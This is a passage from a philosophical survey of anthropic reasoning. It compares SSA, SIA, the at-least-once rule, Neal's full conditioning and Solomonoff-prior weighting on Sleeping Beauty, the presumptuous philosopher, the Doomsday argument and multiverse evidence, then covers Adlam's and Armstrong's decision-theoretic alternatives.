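Someone who learns that it is Monday should then give heads a probability of 20/31, or about 65%, even though they know the coin is fair and has not been tossed yet. The stronger discount needed for Boltzmann brains would raise this to nearly 2/3. With equal odds, each of the four observers would have a probability of 1/4, and the answer would be 1/2.

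Dogramaci and colleagues can restore the 1/2 by reserving some probability for not existing at all. Each of the three undeceived observers gets 1/4, the deceived one gets 1/40, and the remaining 9/40 goes to the coin landing heads and you not existing. The two Mondays are then equally probable. But your existence becomes evidence about the coin, so before you know which day it is, tails has a probability of 20/31. This approach is a version of the rule that favours worlds with more observers.

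Other problems remain. Suppose you are about to open your eyes on a wall that you know will look red, and you think there is a 1% chance that trick lighting is fooling you. If only the observer who sees the false red counts as deceived, opening your eyes cuts that probability to 0.1%, so just looking makes you more confident that the lighting is normal, even though you knew in advance what you would see.

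One way to prevent this is to discount a person's whole life if they are ever deceived. But suppose Harry and Sally wake with their eyes closed, and a fair coin will decide whether both die or both live. If they live, Harry will hallucinate and Sally won't. The discount applies to Harry from the start, but only in the case where they live. If the discount multiplies his weight by 0.1, and some probability is again reserved for not existing, each of them should think they have a 65% chance of dying.

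It is also hard to say who counts as deceived. A person who presses a button marked "red light" and sees a white wall turn red is not deceived, because they know why it looks red. This suggests defining the deceived as those whose rational beliefs are badly wrong, but that is circular, because the discount is supposed to help determine which beliefs are rational. If the definition instead uses the beliefs that would be rational under equal odds, it hardly applies to Boltzmann brains with evidence like ours. Equal odds would already make them doubt the outside world, and such doubt is not badly wrong.

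Dogramaci and colleagues mention, without recommending it, a bias that discounts everyone who lives late in the history of the universe. This is close to Srednicki and Hartle's proposal. It passes the green-room test because it discounts both Tuesdays equally and leaves the probability of heads at 1/2 on Monday. But it does not protect against deception in our era, and it discounts an ordinary astronomer in the distant future as heavily as a Boltzmann brain from the same period.

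## Weighing worlds with different numbers of observers

Equal odds divide a world's probability among the observers in it who might be you. They don't settle how much probability the world should have, which matters when one world contains more such observers than another. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, compare three rules for setting that probability. Each rule multiplies a world's prior probability by a factor and rescales the results so they add up to one. The factor depends on the observers who match you, meaning those with exactly your evidence.

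Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class within the actual world, so the factor is the share of the class that matches you. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the factor is the number of observers who match you. Under the at-least-once rule, which philosophers call compartmentalized conditionalization, the factor is 1 if any observer matches you and 0 otherwise.

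Isaacs and colleagues illustrate the rules with three equally probable worlds. The first contains one person, in a black room. The second contains one person, in a white room. The third contains three people, two in black rooms and one in a white room. You find yourself in a black room, which rules out the second world.

| Rule | First world | Third world |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| SIA | 1/3 | 2/3 |
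| At-least-once | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Many authors treat SIA as an extra step before SSA. They first multiply a world's probability by the size of the reference class, C, and then by the share of the class that matches, M/C, where M is the number of matching observers. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, points out that C then cancels, leaving M. Any class that includes everyone who matches therefore gives the same answer, which is an advantage because there is no agreement on which class to use.

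### Sleeping Beauty

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? SIA gives 1/3, because tails produces two wakings that match her evidence and heads produces one. The at-least-once rule gives 1/2, and so does SSA if the reference class is Beauty's own wakings.

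David Lewis argued that the probability of heads is 1/2 because Beauty always knew she would wake, and so learns nothing when she does. Neal thinks the arguments for 1/3 are conclusive. One of them uses a bet that wins $2 on tails and loses $3 on heads. If Beauty is offered this bet at every waking, she makes money in the long run by accepting, and she should accept if heads has a probability of 1/3. But a Beauty who gave heads a probability of 1/2 could also accept, because she makes the bet twice after tails.

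Elga's argument is better. Suppose somebody tells Beauty that it is Monday. If she had given heads 1/2 and each of the two tails wakings 1/4, she must now give heads 2/3. But the researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin, and it is hard to see how she could know anything that makes a future toss of a fair coin likely to land heads.

Neal adds a companion, the Prince, who sleeps in the same room and takes the same drug, but wakes on both days however the coin lands. When he wakes and sees Beauty awake, he should give heads 1/3, because her being awake was certain after tails and had a probability of 1/2 after heads. The two can discuss everything they know, so it would be odd for Beauty to disagree with him. SSA makes them agree only if they use the same reference class. If the class contains only their own wakings, both arrive at 2/5, since Beauty has one of the three wakings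 after heads and two of the four after tails. If it contains all human wakings, both arrive at about 1/3. The answer 1/2 therefore depends on a reference class that leaves out the Prince.

Neal also gives a version without memory loss. A sailor has a woman in each of two ports and tosses a coin to decide whether to have a child with one of them or with both. If it lands heads, he will have a child only with the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook he has not read. A child of his who knows all this but has not seen the guidebook should give heads a probability of 1/3. Under heads there was only a 1/2 chance that the sailor would have a child with this child's mother, while under tails he was certain to. Few people would dispute this, but a defender of 1/2 in Beauty's case can object that the sailor's child might never have existed, whereas Beauty was sure to wake.

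Lacki thinks the puzzle mixes up different experiments. In one version, Beauty goes through a one-day run and then a two-day run, and wonders which she is in. She is uncertain only about the day, so she can count days and give the short run 1/3. In another version, the experimenters have picked one of the runs by a fixed process unknown to her. Lacki then gives the short run 1/2, because the number of wakings isn't evidence about which run they picked. Learning that it is Monday should not change this, since both runs include a Monday waking.

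Ordinary updating cannot give Beauty a credence of 1/2 in heads both before and after she learns that it is Monday, unless she was already sure that it was not Tuesday. Lacki's framework, fine-graining with auxiliary indexicals, avoids this conflict by giving up a single set of probabilities. Beauty has a separate provisional judgement about the physical facts for each position she might occupy, and what she learns about her position changes only the weight she puts on each judgement. This keeps facts about "me" and "now" from counting directly for or against a theory, but it requires abandoning Bayes' rule over centres, which is a lot to give up for one answer.

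### The presumptuous philosopher

The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised the standard objection to SIA. In his thought experiment, two theories of the universe are equally well supported, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because under SIA the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely.

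Suppose the physicists run the experiment anyway and the result favours the smaller theory. If such experiments mislead only once in a million times, the philosopher's odds fall to a million to one, still in favour of the larger theory, though most people side with the physicists. Under SSA, if the same share of observers match in both theories, the odds start out even and the experiment moves them to a million to one in favour of the smaller theory.

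Neal thinks this reaction fails to distinguish theories that differ in how large the universe is from theories that differ only in how densely observers fill it. He illustrates the second case with L. S. Marochnik's 1983 theory that planets like the Earth can form only in a narrow region of the galaxy. The table shows the odds of Marochnik's theory against one that allows these planets everywhere, assuming that the region contains 5% of the places where they could otherwise form and that the two theories start out equally probable.

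| What astronomers know | SIA | SSA |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth exists | 1 to 20 | 1 to 1 |
| The Sun is inside the region | 1 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

Neal compares this to a theory that a certain fish lives only in acidic lakes. Finding the fish in a nearby acidic lake doesn't help decide whether it also lives in other lakes. By that standard, SIA gives the right result once astronomers have located the Sun, and SSA gives the discovery too much weight.

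He then imagines companions again, this time a dozen plasma beings in every star. Those in the Sun didn't need a planet in order to exist. When they discover us, they should count our existence against Marochnik's theory, which made it unlikely that their star would have an inhabited planet. Their odds fall to 1 to 20, then return to even when they learn where the Sun is. They therefore agree with SIA without any special assumption about observers.

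The star-beings can also agree with humans who use SSA, but only if they include us in their reference class. They must then favour Marochnik's theory by 20 to 1 before observing any planets, because being a star-being is less surprising if there are few planet-dwellers. Neal concludes that only someone who accepts this kind of reasoning can call SIA presumptuous here. This is a good defence of SIA for theories that differ in density. He draws no firm conclusion about theories that differ in the size of the universe, which is the case that troubles most people.

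### The Doomsday argument

Suppose about 60 billion people were born before you, and humanity will either die out early, after 200 billion births, or spread through the galaxy and reach 200 trillion. Based on what you know about asteroids, wars and other risks, you give early extinction a probability of 5%.

Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, your chance of having any particular birth rank is 1 in 200 billion if doom is early and 1 in 200 trillion if it is not. Learning your rank therefore multiplies the odds of early doom by 1,000, from 1:19 to about 53:1. SIA cancels this factor because it favours the longer history by 1,000:1 before you learn your rank.

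| Stage | Probability of early doom |
|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence | 5% |
| SSA, after using the birth rank | 98% |
| SIA, before using the birth rank | 0.005% |
| SIA, after using the birth rank | 5% |

Isaacs and colleagues make the SSA result look even stranger with a doomsday device that has a known one-in-a-million chance of going off. If humanity would otherwise go on to have a billion times as many members, SSA implies that we should be almost certain the device will go off, even though it is working properly and the one-in-a-million estimate is correct.

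Neal objects that the result depends on facts that have no bearing on extinction. If archaeologists discovered that another 100 billion people had lived in ancient China, everyone's birth rank would rise, and with the numbers he uses, the argument for early doom would lose half its force. It would also matter whether descendants with computers in their brains count as human. He also reverses the argument to reason about the past. Someone alone on a remote island, who knows that an asteroid will kill everybody else first, will be the last human to die. By the same logic, this person should suspect that historians have greatly exaggerated how many people ever lived. Similarly, a villager in the Himalayas might know that only about 100 people live as high up as she does, and have heard that the world's population is either a few million or a few billion. Her altitude would then count against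 the larger figure by a factor of about 1,000.

Lacki calls the Doomsday argument a presumptuous philosopher in reverse. If we found a civilisation that filled a galaxy, someone who relied on SSA might have to conclude that astronomers had faked the data. He doesn't accept SIA's repair either, because nobody starts out thinking a galactic future enormously more likely than extinction and then returns to a sensible figure after learning the date. This second objection seems less serious, because the 0.005% in the table is the probability assigned by someone who knows that they exist but has no idea when, and no real person has ever been in that position.

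On Lacki's view, Doomsday reasoning can work for an outside observer but fails when you apply it to yourself. An outsider who picks one human at random from the whole of history, and gets number 60 billion, should raise their confidence in a short history from 5% to 98%, because the draw had 200 trillion possible results in a long history and only 200 billion in a short one. But you weren't picked by a draw, and both histories contain a 60-billionth human with your evidence, so that person's existence doesn't favour either. If the outsider tells you that the draw picked you, you should also move to 98%, because it was 1,000 times more likely to pick you from the short history. SIA gives the same answers in both cases, so one can accept this part of Lacki's view without accepting his framework.

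### Conditioning on every memory

Neal's own proposal, full non-indexical conditioning, uses neither SSA nor SIA. You condition on the fact that somebody exists with exactly your memories, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, but not on the fact that those memories are yours.

This is the at-least-once rule applied to extremely detailed evidence. Let ε be the chance that a given observer has your exact memories. If a theory contains n observers who might have had them, the probability that at least one does is

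1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ nε

where the approximation holds as long as nε is much smaller than one. Doubling the number of observers doubles the probability, just as under SIA. In Beauty's case, a fly might crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday. Two wakings give her exact experience two chances to occur, so heads gets 1/3.

Neal's method needs no reference class. Neal tests it on the theory that all bacteria are intelligent. Bacteria outnumber humans by about 10²¹ to one, so under SSA you would probably have been a bacterium if the theory were true, and this makes the theory about 10²¹ times less probable. Neal's method leaves the theory's probability unchanged, because intelligent bacteria would not make it any more or less likely that someone with your memories exists.

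But the answer changes with the amount of detail in Beauty's experience, even when the details are irrelevant. If she wakes with no distinguishing experience and then tosses her own coin a few times, her probability that the researchers' coin landed heads falls, whatever results she gets.

| Tosses she has seen | Probability of heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 35% |
| Very many | 33% |

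She knows before the first toss that either result will lower the probability to 40%, so it is strange for her to wait for the result before lowering it. Isaacs and colleagues raise the same objection to the at-least-once rule. Neal can answer that a real Beauty has countless details in her mind from the moment she wakes, so she is never in the first row. That preserves the answer in practice, but it suggests that the number of observers is what matters and the details are a proxy for it.

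The approximation also fails in a big enough universe, where somebody is almost certain to have your memories whichever theory is true. Neal estimates that there are about 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of human memories, and at most 10⁴² observers in the observable universe. Duplicates would become likely only in a universe larger than the observable one by a factor of about 10 to the power of 30 billion. He advises against trusting intuitions about anything so vast. But many cosmologists take infinite universes seriously, and his method gives no way to learn from observation in those.

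### Evidence for many universes

Another awkward consequence of the at-least-once rule is that detailed evidence strongly favors many universes. Isaacs and colleagues imagine reading a 410-page book of random letters. They compare a single universe with a set of 10¹⁰⁰ universes, which has a prior probability of one in a million. Somebody is nearly 10¹⁰⁰ times more likely to read exactly this book if there are 10¹⁰⁰ universes, so under the rule, reading it raises the odds of many universes to about 10⁹⁴ to 1. Reading a history of the Napoleonic wars would have the same effect, and eating a sandwich would have roughly the same effect. SIA also favors many universes in these cases. SSA doesn't, because more universes also contain more people who are reading something else.

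Physicists have a more specific reason to suspect that there are many universes. Life seems to need physical constants within narrow ranges, so any one universe was unlikely to support it, but among many universes some probably would. The philosophers Ian Hacking and Roger White called this a fallacy. A gambler who sees a double six should not conclude that there have been many earlier rolls, because earlier rolls would not have made this one more likely to be a double six. Similarly, the existence of other universes doesn't make it more likely that this one contains life.

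Isaacs and colleagues reply that you can only use the phrase "this universe" from inside a universe with life in it, so its meaning depends on which universes turned out to have life, rather than being fixed in advance. To show how much this matters, they compare one universe with four, where each universe is a room in one of four colours. The table gives the factor by which finding yourself in a black room raises the odds of four universes.

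| Rule | If every universe has an observer | If one in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1 | 3.4 |
| SIA | 4 | 4 |
| At-least-once | 2.7 | 3.8 |

All three rules favour four universes when life is rare, but under SIA the rarity of life does not affect how strongly. White had pointed out that, on this kind of reasoning, rarer life would not strengthen the case for many universes, but he also thought it would weaken the case. Isaacs and colleagues show that it would not, because rarer life lowers the expected number of observers in the same proportion whether there is one universe or many. SIA therefore supports many universes regardless of what physicists have discovered about the constants.

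Isaacs and colleagues also proved a result that doesn't depend on which of these rules you choose. If each universe has the same independent chance p of containing life, your evidence favours n universes over one whenever n is less than 1/p. Schwarz's example illustrates the proof for two universes. In it, the chance that exactly one universe is inhabited is 32% if there are two universes and 20% if there is one. An extra empty universe can't affect what anybody sees, so the ratio of these chances stays the same once you take account of your evidence, and the odds of two universes over one rise by a factor of at least 1.6.

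One premise of the theorem is that two worlds with the same inhabited universes must gain or lose probability together. Schwarz's treatment of empty universes violates this premise if it counts them as places where one might have been, because an extra empty universe then lowers a world's share of the probability. The theorem is sound, but instead of refuting Schwarz it shows that he has to reject this premise.

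### A weighting formula

Azhar and colleagues extend equal odds from one universe to all the universes that a theory allows. Imagine using the theory to generate a long list of N universes. A universe U, to which the theory gives a chance P(U), appears about N × P(U) times, and each time it contributes n(U) observers who share your subjective state. Now pick one of all these observers at random. The N cancels, and the probability that some claim is true of you is

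Σ P(U) × n_true(U) / Σ P(U) × n(U)

where n_true(U) is the number of those observers in U of whom the claim is true.

In their example, a theory allows two universes. The first has a chance of 1/3 and contains one matching observer, who will have a heart attack within a day. The second has a chance of 2/3 and contains two, one of whom will have a heart attack. The numerator is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1 = 1, and the denominator is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3, so the probability of a heart attack is 60%. Hartle and his collaborators would weight each universe by its chance alone, which gives 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2, or 67%.

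Azhar and colleagues number the matching observers in each universe in any order, then derive the formula from two assumptions. The first is that if you knew which universe was real, every number in it would be equally likely to be yours. The second is that if you knew your number, you would keep the theory's odds between the universes that contain an observer with that number. Suppose the theory gives equal chances to two universes, one with a million matching observers and the other with one. If you learn that you are number 1, the second assumption makes the two universes equally likely. By the first, each of the other 999,999 numbers in the larger universe is as likely as number 1 there. So before you learn your number, the larger universe is a million times as likely as the smaller one.

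The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends mainly on the second assumption. Azhar and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption generalises Elga's claim that Beauty should give heads 1/2 once she knows that it is Monday. Someone who accepts SSA without SIA would reject the assumption, because they would say that being number 1 is evidence for the smaller universe.

They insist that their formula doesn't commit them to SIA, which they reject because of the presumptuous philosopher problem. On their view, the number of observers matters when a single theory assigns chances to different universes, but it doesn't make one theory more probable than another. For example, a small universe might have one matching observer and a large one two. If a fair coin determines which universe exists under a single theory, the formula gives the large universe a probability of 2/3, but if the universes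 belong to rival theories with equal priors, that probability stays at 1/2.

One can defend the difference by saying that chances are part of a theory's content, whereas we choose our priors over theories. Azhar and colleagues also worry that under SIA anyone could make a theory probable just by adding observers to it. But you have the same evidence in both cases, and it is easy to turn one case into the other. Two rival theories become one if a physicist proposes that a random event early in the universe selected which set of laws would hold. Some of the cosmological theories that Azhar and colleagues want to test propose something close to this. If one of the two possible universes had a trillion times as many observers as the other, then under the combined theory you would favour it by a trillion to one, just as the presumptuous philosopher does. Neal remarks that the coin in these puzzles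 could just as well be replaced by whether the 1,341,735th digit of π is odd or even. That is neither a physical chance nor a theory of the universe, so it is unclear which treatment it should get.

In their own example of the flu patient, the doctor was 99% sure that people with the jovian gene existed and vastly outnumbered the rest, and his confidence dropped to 9% when the patient turned out not to have the gene. If a single theory instead gives the larger population a 99% chance and the smaller one a 1% chance, the formula first multiplies the odds of the larger population by 1,001. The patient's rash then divides them by 1,001, which returns the doctor to 99%. So whether the rash is strong evidence or none at all depends on whether we call the two populations rival theories or possible outcomes of one theory.

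Azhar and colleagues are right that the formula doesn't entail SIA, since it doesn't specify priors over theories. But their reasons for weighting by observers within a theory seem to apply equally well between theories, and they offer no principle for treating the two cases differently.

### What the Solomonoff prior implies

A two-part hypothesis, with one program for the world and another for the agent's location, determines how observers are weighted. If the second program searches for humans and then numbers them, each of the N humans in a world gets 1/N of that world's weight, which is SSA with humans as the reference class. If it uses coordinates in a space of fixed size, every matching place adds the same weight, which is SIA. If the space grows along with the number of observers, each place gets less weight, which cancels the advantage of having more observers. The table compares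 these two methods with the others and applies the formula of Azhar and colleagues to Doomsday, which they left for later work.

| Method | Beauty: heads | Odds for the theory with a trillion times as many observers | Early doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1 to 1 | 98% |
| SIA | 1/3 | A trillion to 1 | 5% |
| At-least-once rule | 1/2 | 1 to 1 | 5% |
| Neal's full conditioning | 1/3 | A trillion to 1, unless duplicates are likely | 5% |
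| Lacki's fine-graining | 1/2 | 1 to 1 | 5% |
| Formula of Azhar and colleagues | 1/3 | 1 to 1 between rival theories | 5% |
| Two-part prior, numbered observers | 1/2 | 1 to 1 | 98% |
| Two-part prior, coordinates | 1/3 | A trillion to 1 at equal size, 1 to 1 at equal density | 5% |

Many people would like to answer 1/3, 1 to 1 and 5%. Only two rows allow this combination. One relies on a doubtful distinction between chances and theories, and the other relies on coordinates, which make a person's weight depend on the amount of empty space.

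The full Solomonoff prior contains programs of both kinds and many others, so its implications are harder to work out. In an online debate, one contributor argued that the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion does not follow from it. Each hypothesis that predicts your observations combines a theory with your place in it, such as "the large theory, and I am person number 538". Naming person k takes about log₂ k bits, which gives that pair a weight of about 1/k. The sum of 1/k over a trillion people is about 28, so the large theory gains a factor of 28 instead of a trillion. The contributor was uneasy because this factor falls to about 10 if both populations grow tenfold.

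Other participants pointed out that even 28 is too much. A program has to mark where a number ends, and this takes extra bits. In the ring's code for small numbers, for example, the first position has a weight of 1/2, the next two share 1/4, the next four share 1/8 and so on, so the total weight never exceeds 1. A trillion observers therefore have at most twice the weight of the first one alone.

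On any universal machine, the weights of a theory paired with each of its possible locations provably sum to at most a constant times the weight of the theory itself, so no theory can gain without limit by adding observers. But the constant depends on the machine, and this is only an upper bound. If a lone observer in a huge universe takes hundreds of bits to locate, a theory that fills the same space with observers can still gain a factor of a trillion before it reaches the bound.

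The same dispute arises on a smaller scale in the Sleeping Beauty problem. "Heads" completely describes one waking, while each tails waking needs an extra bit for the day, so the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and heads gets 1/2. A defender of 1/3 replied that "Tuesday" is also a complete description, because only tails leads to a Tuesday waking, so that waking should also have weight 1/2. The Monday waking after tails takes two bits, but it can be written as "tails, Monday" or "Monday, tails", and together these also weigh 1/2. All three wakings then have equal weight, so heads gets 1/3.

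This reply leaves out some descriptions. If a program may give the day first, "Monday, heads" is another description of the heads waking, and "tails, Tuesday" is another description of the Tuesday waking.

| Waking | Coin first | Day first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

With both orders equally likely, heads gets 3/8 rather than the usual 1/2 or 1/3. The defender admitted having no general proof, and none seems possible, because changing the universal machine can multiply these weights by far more than the factor of two in odds that separates 1/2 from 1/3. The Solomonoff prior limits how much weight a trillion observers can add, but it doesn't determine how much one extra waking adds.

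The contributor who had started the debate later argued for the other side, using a game played for chocolate bars. In the game, a powerful being tosses a fair coin to decide whether to copy you. If it does, it later shoots one particular copy. Your prior is 1/2 for having no copy and 1/4 for being each of the two people who exist if you are copied. The being offers three deals, the last only after the shooting.

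| Deal | Not copied | Copy who survives | Copy who dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +2 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Second | 0 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Third | −2 | +2.1 | |
| Total | 0 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

The first two deals look good by your odds. After the shooting, according to the argument, the survivor no longer needs a bit to specify which copy they are, so the odds between having been copied and not return to 1 to 1, and the third deal looks good too. Someone who accepts all three loses chocolate if the being made a copy and breaks even otherwise.

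But the third step is a mistake, as a reply to the game pointed out. Surviving is ordinary evidence that you are not the copy who died. Ruling out that position leaves weights of 1/2 and 1/4, so the odds that you were never copied are 2 to 1 and you should refuse the last deal. An agent that updates properly can't be led into a sure loss this way. It still accepts the first deal, in which a fair coin toss either gives two bars to one person or takes a total of 3.8 bars from two people. An agent that gave 1/3 to each of the three positions would refuse that deal, and so would one that kept the probability of having been copied at 1/2 but cared as much about its copy's chocolate as about its own.

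## Choosing actions without self-locating probabilities

An agent that cares about its copies can make the same choices as an agent with different self-locating probabilities, so some philosophers and decision theorists have proposed doing without these probabilities. On their view, an agent can choose actions using only its values and a prior over third-person hypotheses.

### Pure and superficial uncertainty

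In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that there are often no correct odds. She first sets aside everyday cases, such as waking without an alarm and not knowing the time. In each possible world, the person wakes at only one time, and facts about human sleep make some times more likely than others. Adlam calls this uncertainty superficially self-locating because it is really uncertainty about which world is actual.

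Uncertainty is purely self-locating when everyone you might be belongs to the same world. Adlam, in *Questioning Self-Location*, gives the example of scientists who put you to sleep, make seven duplicates of you, each with hair in a different colour of the rainbow, and destroy your original body. When you wake, you don't know the colour of your hair. Like Lewis's gods, you could know every physical fact about the seven and still not know which one you are. No physical process assigns you to one of them, so facts about a process can't determine the probability that you are a particular one.

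Adlam accepts that reason and evidence may determine the probabilities of whole worlds. But she allows an agent to divide each world's probability among its matching observers in any way, as long as the parts sum to that world's probability.

### Odds that record what an agent wants

One of her arguments concerns bets. Suppose five copies of you spend a year in a coma. Their keepers give them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 and feed them in proportion to those numbers, so that their final weights have the same ratios. When the copies wake, they each bet on their own number before they can tell how heavy they are.

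| Guess | Share of copies who win | Share of total body weight that wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 11% |
| 10 | 20% | 56% |

If the copies want as many winners as possible, they should all guess 1. If they care more about heavier copies, they should guess 10. Adlam thinks neither goal is irrational. Similarly, you might ignore the winnings of Boltzmann brains because they will not live to spend them, and so bet as if you were certain not to be one.

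In general, if you put a weight cᵢ on the winnings of copy i, your best bets are the ones you would make if you assigned probability cᵢ / Σc to being copy i. The weights express your goal, so once you have chosen it, you have nothing left to discover about the odds. With a loaded die, by contrast, someone who has decided to win as often as possible must still find out how the die is loaded. Adlam concludes that, for practical purposes, pure self-locating odds only encode goals.

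But bets can differ from beliefs in ordinary cases too. Someone who will die if a fair coin lands heads has no use for winnings in that case, so she may bet everything on tails while still giving heads a probability of 1/2. Adlam can answer that a series of tosses would show the coin to be fair whatever the bettor wanted, while no experiment could reveal the odds of being a particular duplicate. Adlam's argument therefore depends on there being no such experiment, and the bets add little support to it.

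### Bertrand's paradox

The usual argument for equal odds uses a principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that one has no reason to distinguish. Bertrand's paradox is that these probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

Suppose you drop a needle on floorboards that are as wide as the needle is long. If every angle is equally likely, the needle crosses a crack with probability 2/π, or about 64%. If instead the distance it spans across the boards is equally likely to be anything from zero to its full length, the probability is 50%. The first answer is right for a needle dropped blindly, because nothing about the drop favours any angle, but it may be wrong for someone who aims at the cracks. The way the needle is dropped determines which possibilities, if any, are equally likely, and experiments can check this.

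Adlam argues that in a pure case of self-locating uncertainty, nothing determines how to divide the probability. We could give an equal share to each observer or to each kilogram. The philosopher David Builes replied that indifference among observers already specifies how to divide it. Adlam answers that a rule giving an equal share to each face of a die is just as specific, but fails when the die is loaded. Builes also pointed out that there is no reason to favour one observer over another. Adlam holds that the lack of any possible reason leaves the odds undetermined rather than equal.

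This shows that equal odds need more justification than an appeal to "indifference". But observers seem a less arbitrary unit than kilograms, since the question is which observer one is.

### What follows for cosmology

Adlam thinks you may be confident that you are neither a simulation nor a Boltzmann brain, even if most minds with your experiences are one or the other. She also rejects explanations of the physical constants that rely on the chance of finding oneself in a suitable universe. Cosmologists know that there is no obvious way to set such chances in an infinite multiverse. Adlam says the same of a finite one, where counting universes is natural but not required. Her objection does not apply to Carter's original principle, which is only that we must be somewhere that observers can exist.

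She goes further and denies that pure odds can help to test theories. In her view, learning where you are within a world should not change your confidence about which world is actual, so the presumptuous philosopher is wrong to tell the physicists which theory to favor, whatever rule he used.

The best reply to Adlam is that this view lets an agent expect heads with a probability above 1/2 even when it knows its coin is fair. Suppose two copies of an agent, A and B, are each about to toss a fair coin, which gives four equally probable worlds. Adlam lets the agent divide each world's probability between A and B as it likes. It could be certain of being A in the world where only A gets heads, and certain of being B in the world where only B does. It would then expect heads with probability 3/4. With 20 copies, it could be almost certain of heads. To prevent this, Adlam would need a rule such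 as the one Dogramaci and colleagues call deference to future chance, which sets an agent's confidence in the outcome of a future toss equal to that outcome's known chance.

That rule alone permits unequal odds, because an agent could be 90% confident of being A in all four worlds. Elga had an argument that closes the gap. While a man called Al and his duplicate sleep, someone tosses a coin with a 10% chance of heads, and then both wake. Let a and d be your odds of being Al and the duplicate. Suppose you learn that either the coin landed heads and you are Al, or it landed tails and you are the duplicate. Elga says you should still give heads 10%, as you would if the coin had simply decided which of the two to wake. Bayes' rule gives

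P(heads) = 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9d)

which equals 0.1 only if a = d.

Adlam objects that the new information turns pure uncertainty into the superficial kind, because it leaves only one candidate in each world, and that odds calculated beforehand may therefore no longer apply. Her position is consistent, but it breaks the usual link between a conditional probability and what one should believe after learning the condition.

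The rule Adlam relies on for testing theories has a similar problem. Suppose one world contains a single person, with red hair, and another contains two people, one with red hair and one with blue. You wake thinking the worlds equally likely and have not seen your hair. Seeing blue would prove that you are in the second world, so seeing red must raise the probability of the first, unless you were already certain that your hair wasn't blue. If you think you are equally likely to be either person in the second world, seeing red raises the probability of the first from 1/2 to 2/3. Dogramaci and colleagues use a case of this kind to show that, on some readings, the rule conflicts with Bayesian updating.

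Adlam prefers methods that set the odds of worlds separately, and names the at-least-once rule as one. But an agent using that rule can't learn from observation in a very large universe, so her argument may undermine ordinary measurements as well as the multiverse.

### One policy for all the copies

An agent may not need to assign probabilities to the positions it might occupy to decide how to act, even if correct ones exist. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) has identical copies of an agent choose one policy by its effects on the whole world. The copies use the probability an outsider would give each world, their own values, and the fact that they will all make the same choice.

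His main example offers Sleeping Beauty a coupon at each waking, which pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If her policy is to pay x, she loses x after heads and gains 1 − x at each of two wakings after tails. If she adds up the gains of all her wakings, the policy is worth

½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

so she should buy at any price below 2/3 of a pound. If she averages over the wakings in each world, it is worth

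½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x

and she should buy only below 1/2. The table shows what happens at a price of 60p.

| How she values gains | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds them up | −60p | +80p | +10p |
| Averages them | −60p | +40p | −10p |

Both Beauties assign tails a probability of 1/2. The first bets as if the probability were 2/3, but only because she wins twice if the coin lands tails.

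Averaging gives answers that depend on which bystanders are counted, just as SSA's answers depend on the choice of reference class. If Beauty averages over other people as well, her highest price rises to 57p with one bystander and 65p with ten, and approaches two-thirds of a pound as the number of bystanders grows.

Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, warns that Beauty can let the number of copies affect her odds or her values, but not both. If she gave tails a probability of 2/3 and also added up the gains of both wakings, she would pay up to 80p for a ticket that pays £1 on tails. At 75p, that policy loses 12.5p on average.

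Selfish agents are harder to handle. Suppose only one of two otherwise identical people, Beauty or Snow White, is created if a coin lands heads, and both are created if it lands tails. If a selfish Beauty cares about the heads world only when she is the one who exists there, she will pay up to 2/3. If she cares about whichever of them exists after heads, but only about herself after tails, she will pay up to 1/2. Armstrong takes this to show that selfishness has no single clear meaning.

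This is a problem for his treatment of the presumptuous philosopher. He says a philosopher who adds up everyone's gains will bet on the larger universe at enormous odds, because so many copies of him collect the winnings. He says a selfish philosopher will bet at even odds, but this holds only for the second kind of selfishness. A philosopher who counts a universe only if he himself exists there will also accept the enormous odds.

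Armstrong's treatment of the Doomsday argument is more convincing. In the earlier example, humanity has a 5% chance of ending after 200 billion births and a 95% chance of reaching 200 trillion. Someone who averages gains over all humans can choose between a ticket that pays £1 if humanity reaches the larger number and one that pays £1 if an unrelated event with a 95% chance occurs. The second ticket is worth about 51 times as much to them, because it can also pay out if humanity ends early, when the £1 is averaged over fewer people. They therefore act as if they feared early extinction, even though they still give it a probability of 5%.

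Copies that are not quite identical may choose differently. Armstrong lets such agents adopt any belief about how their choices are related, provided the belief comes true if they all hold it. He leaves open how they should divide the gains when they disagree.

### Dai's change of mind

Dai had already given up UDASSA, which weights observers by the length of their descriptions, for similar reasons. In his thought experiment about the mad scientist's die, from *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, the scientist also supports your family if you correctly guess whether the die landed on 0. Dai took UDASSA to imply a 91% probability of 0, but he would still answer "no", because that answer helps the family in nine cases out of ten and the family receives the money only once, however many copies of you there are.

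In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) worried that an AI built on UDASSA could never come to believe in anything uncomputable, whatever it observed. He proposed treating the weights on outcomes as a measure of how much one cares about them.

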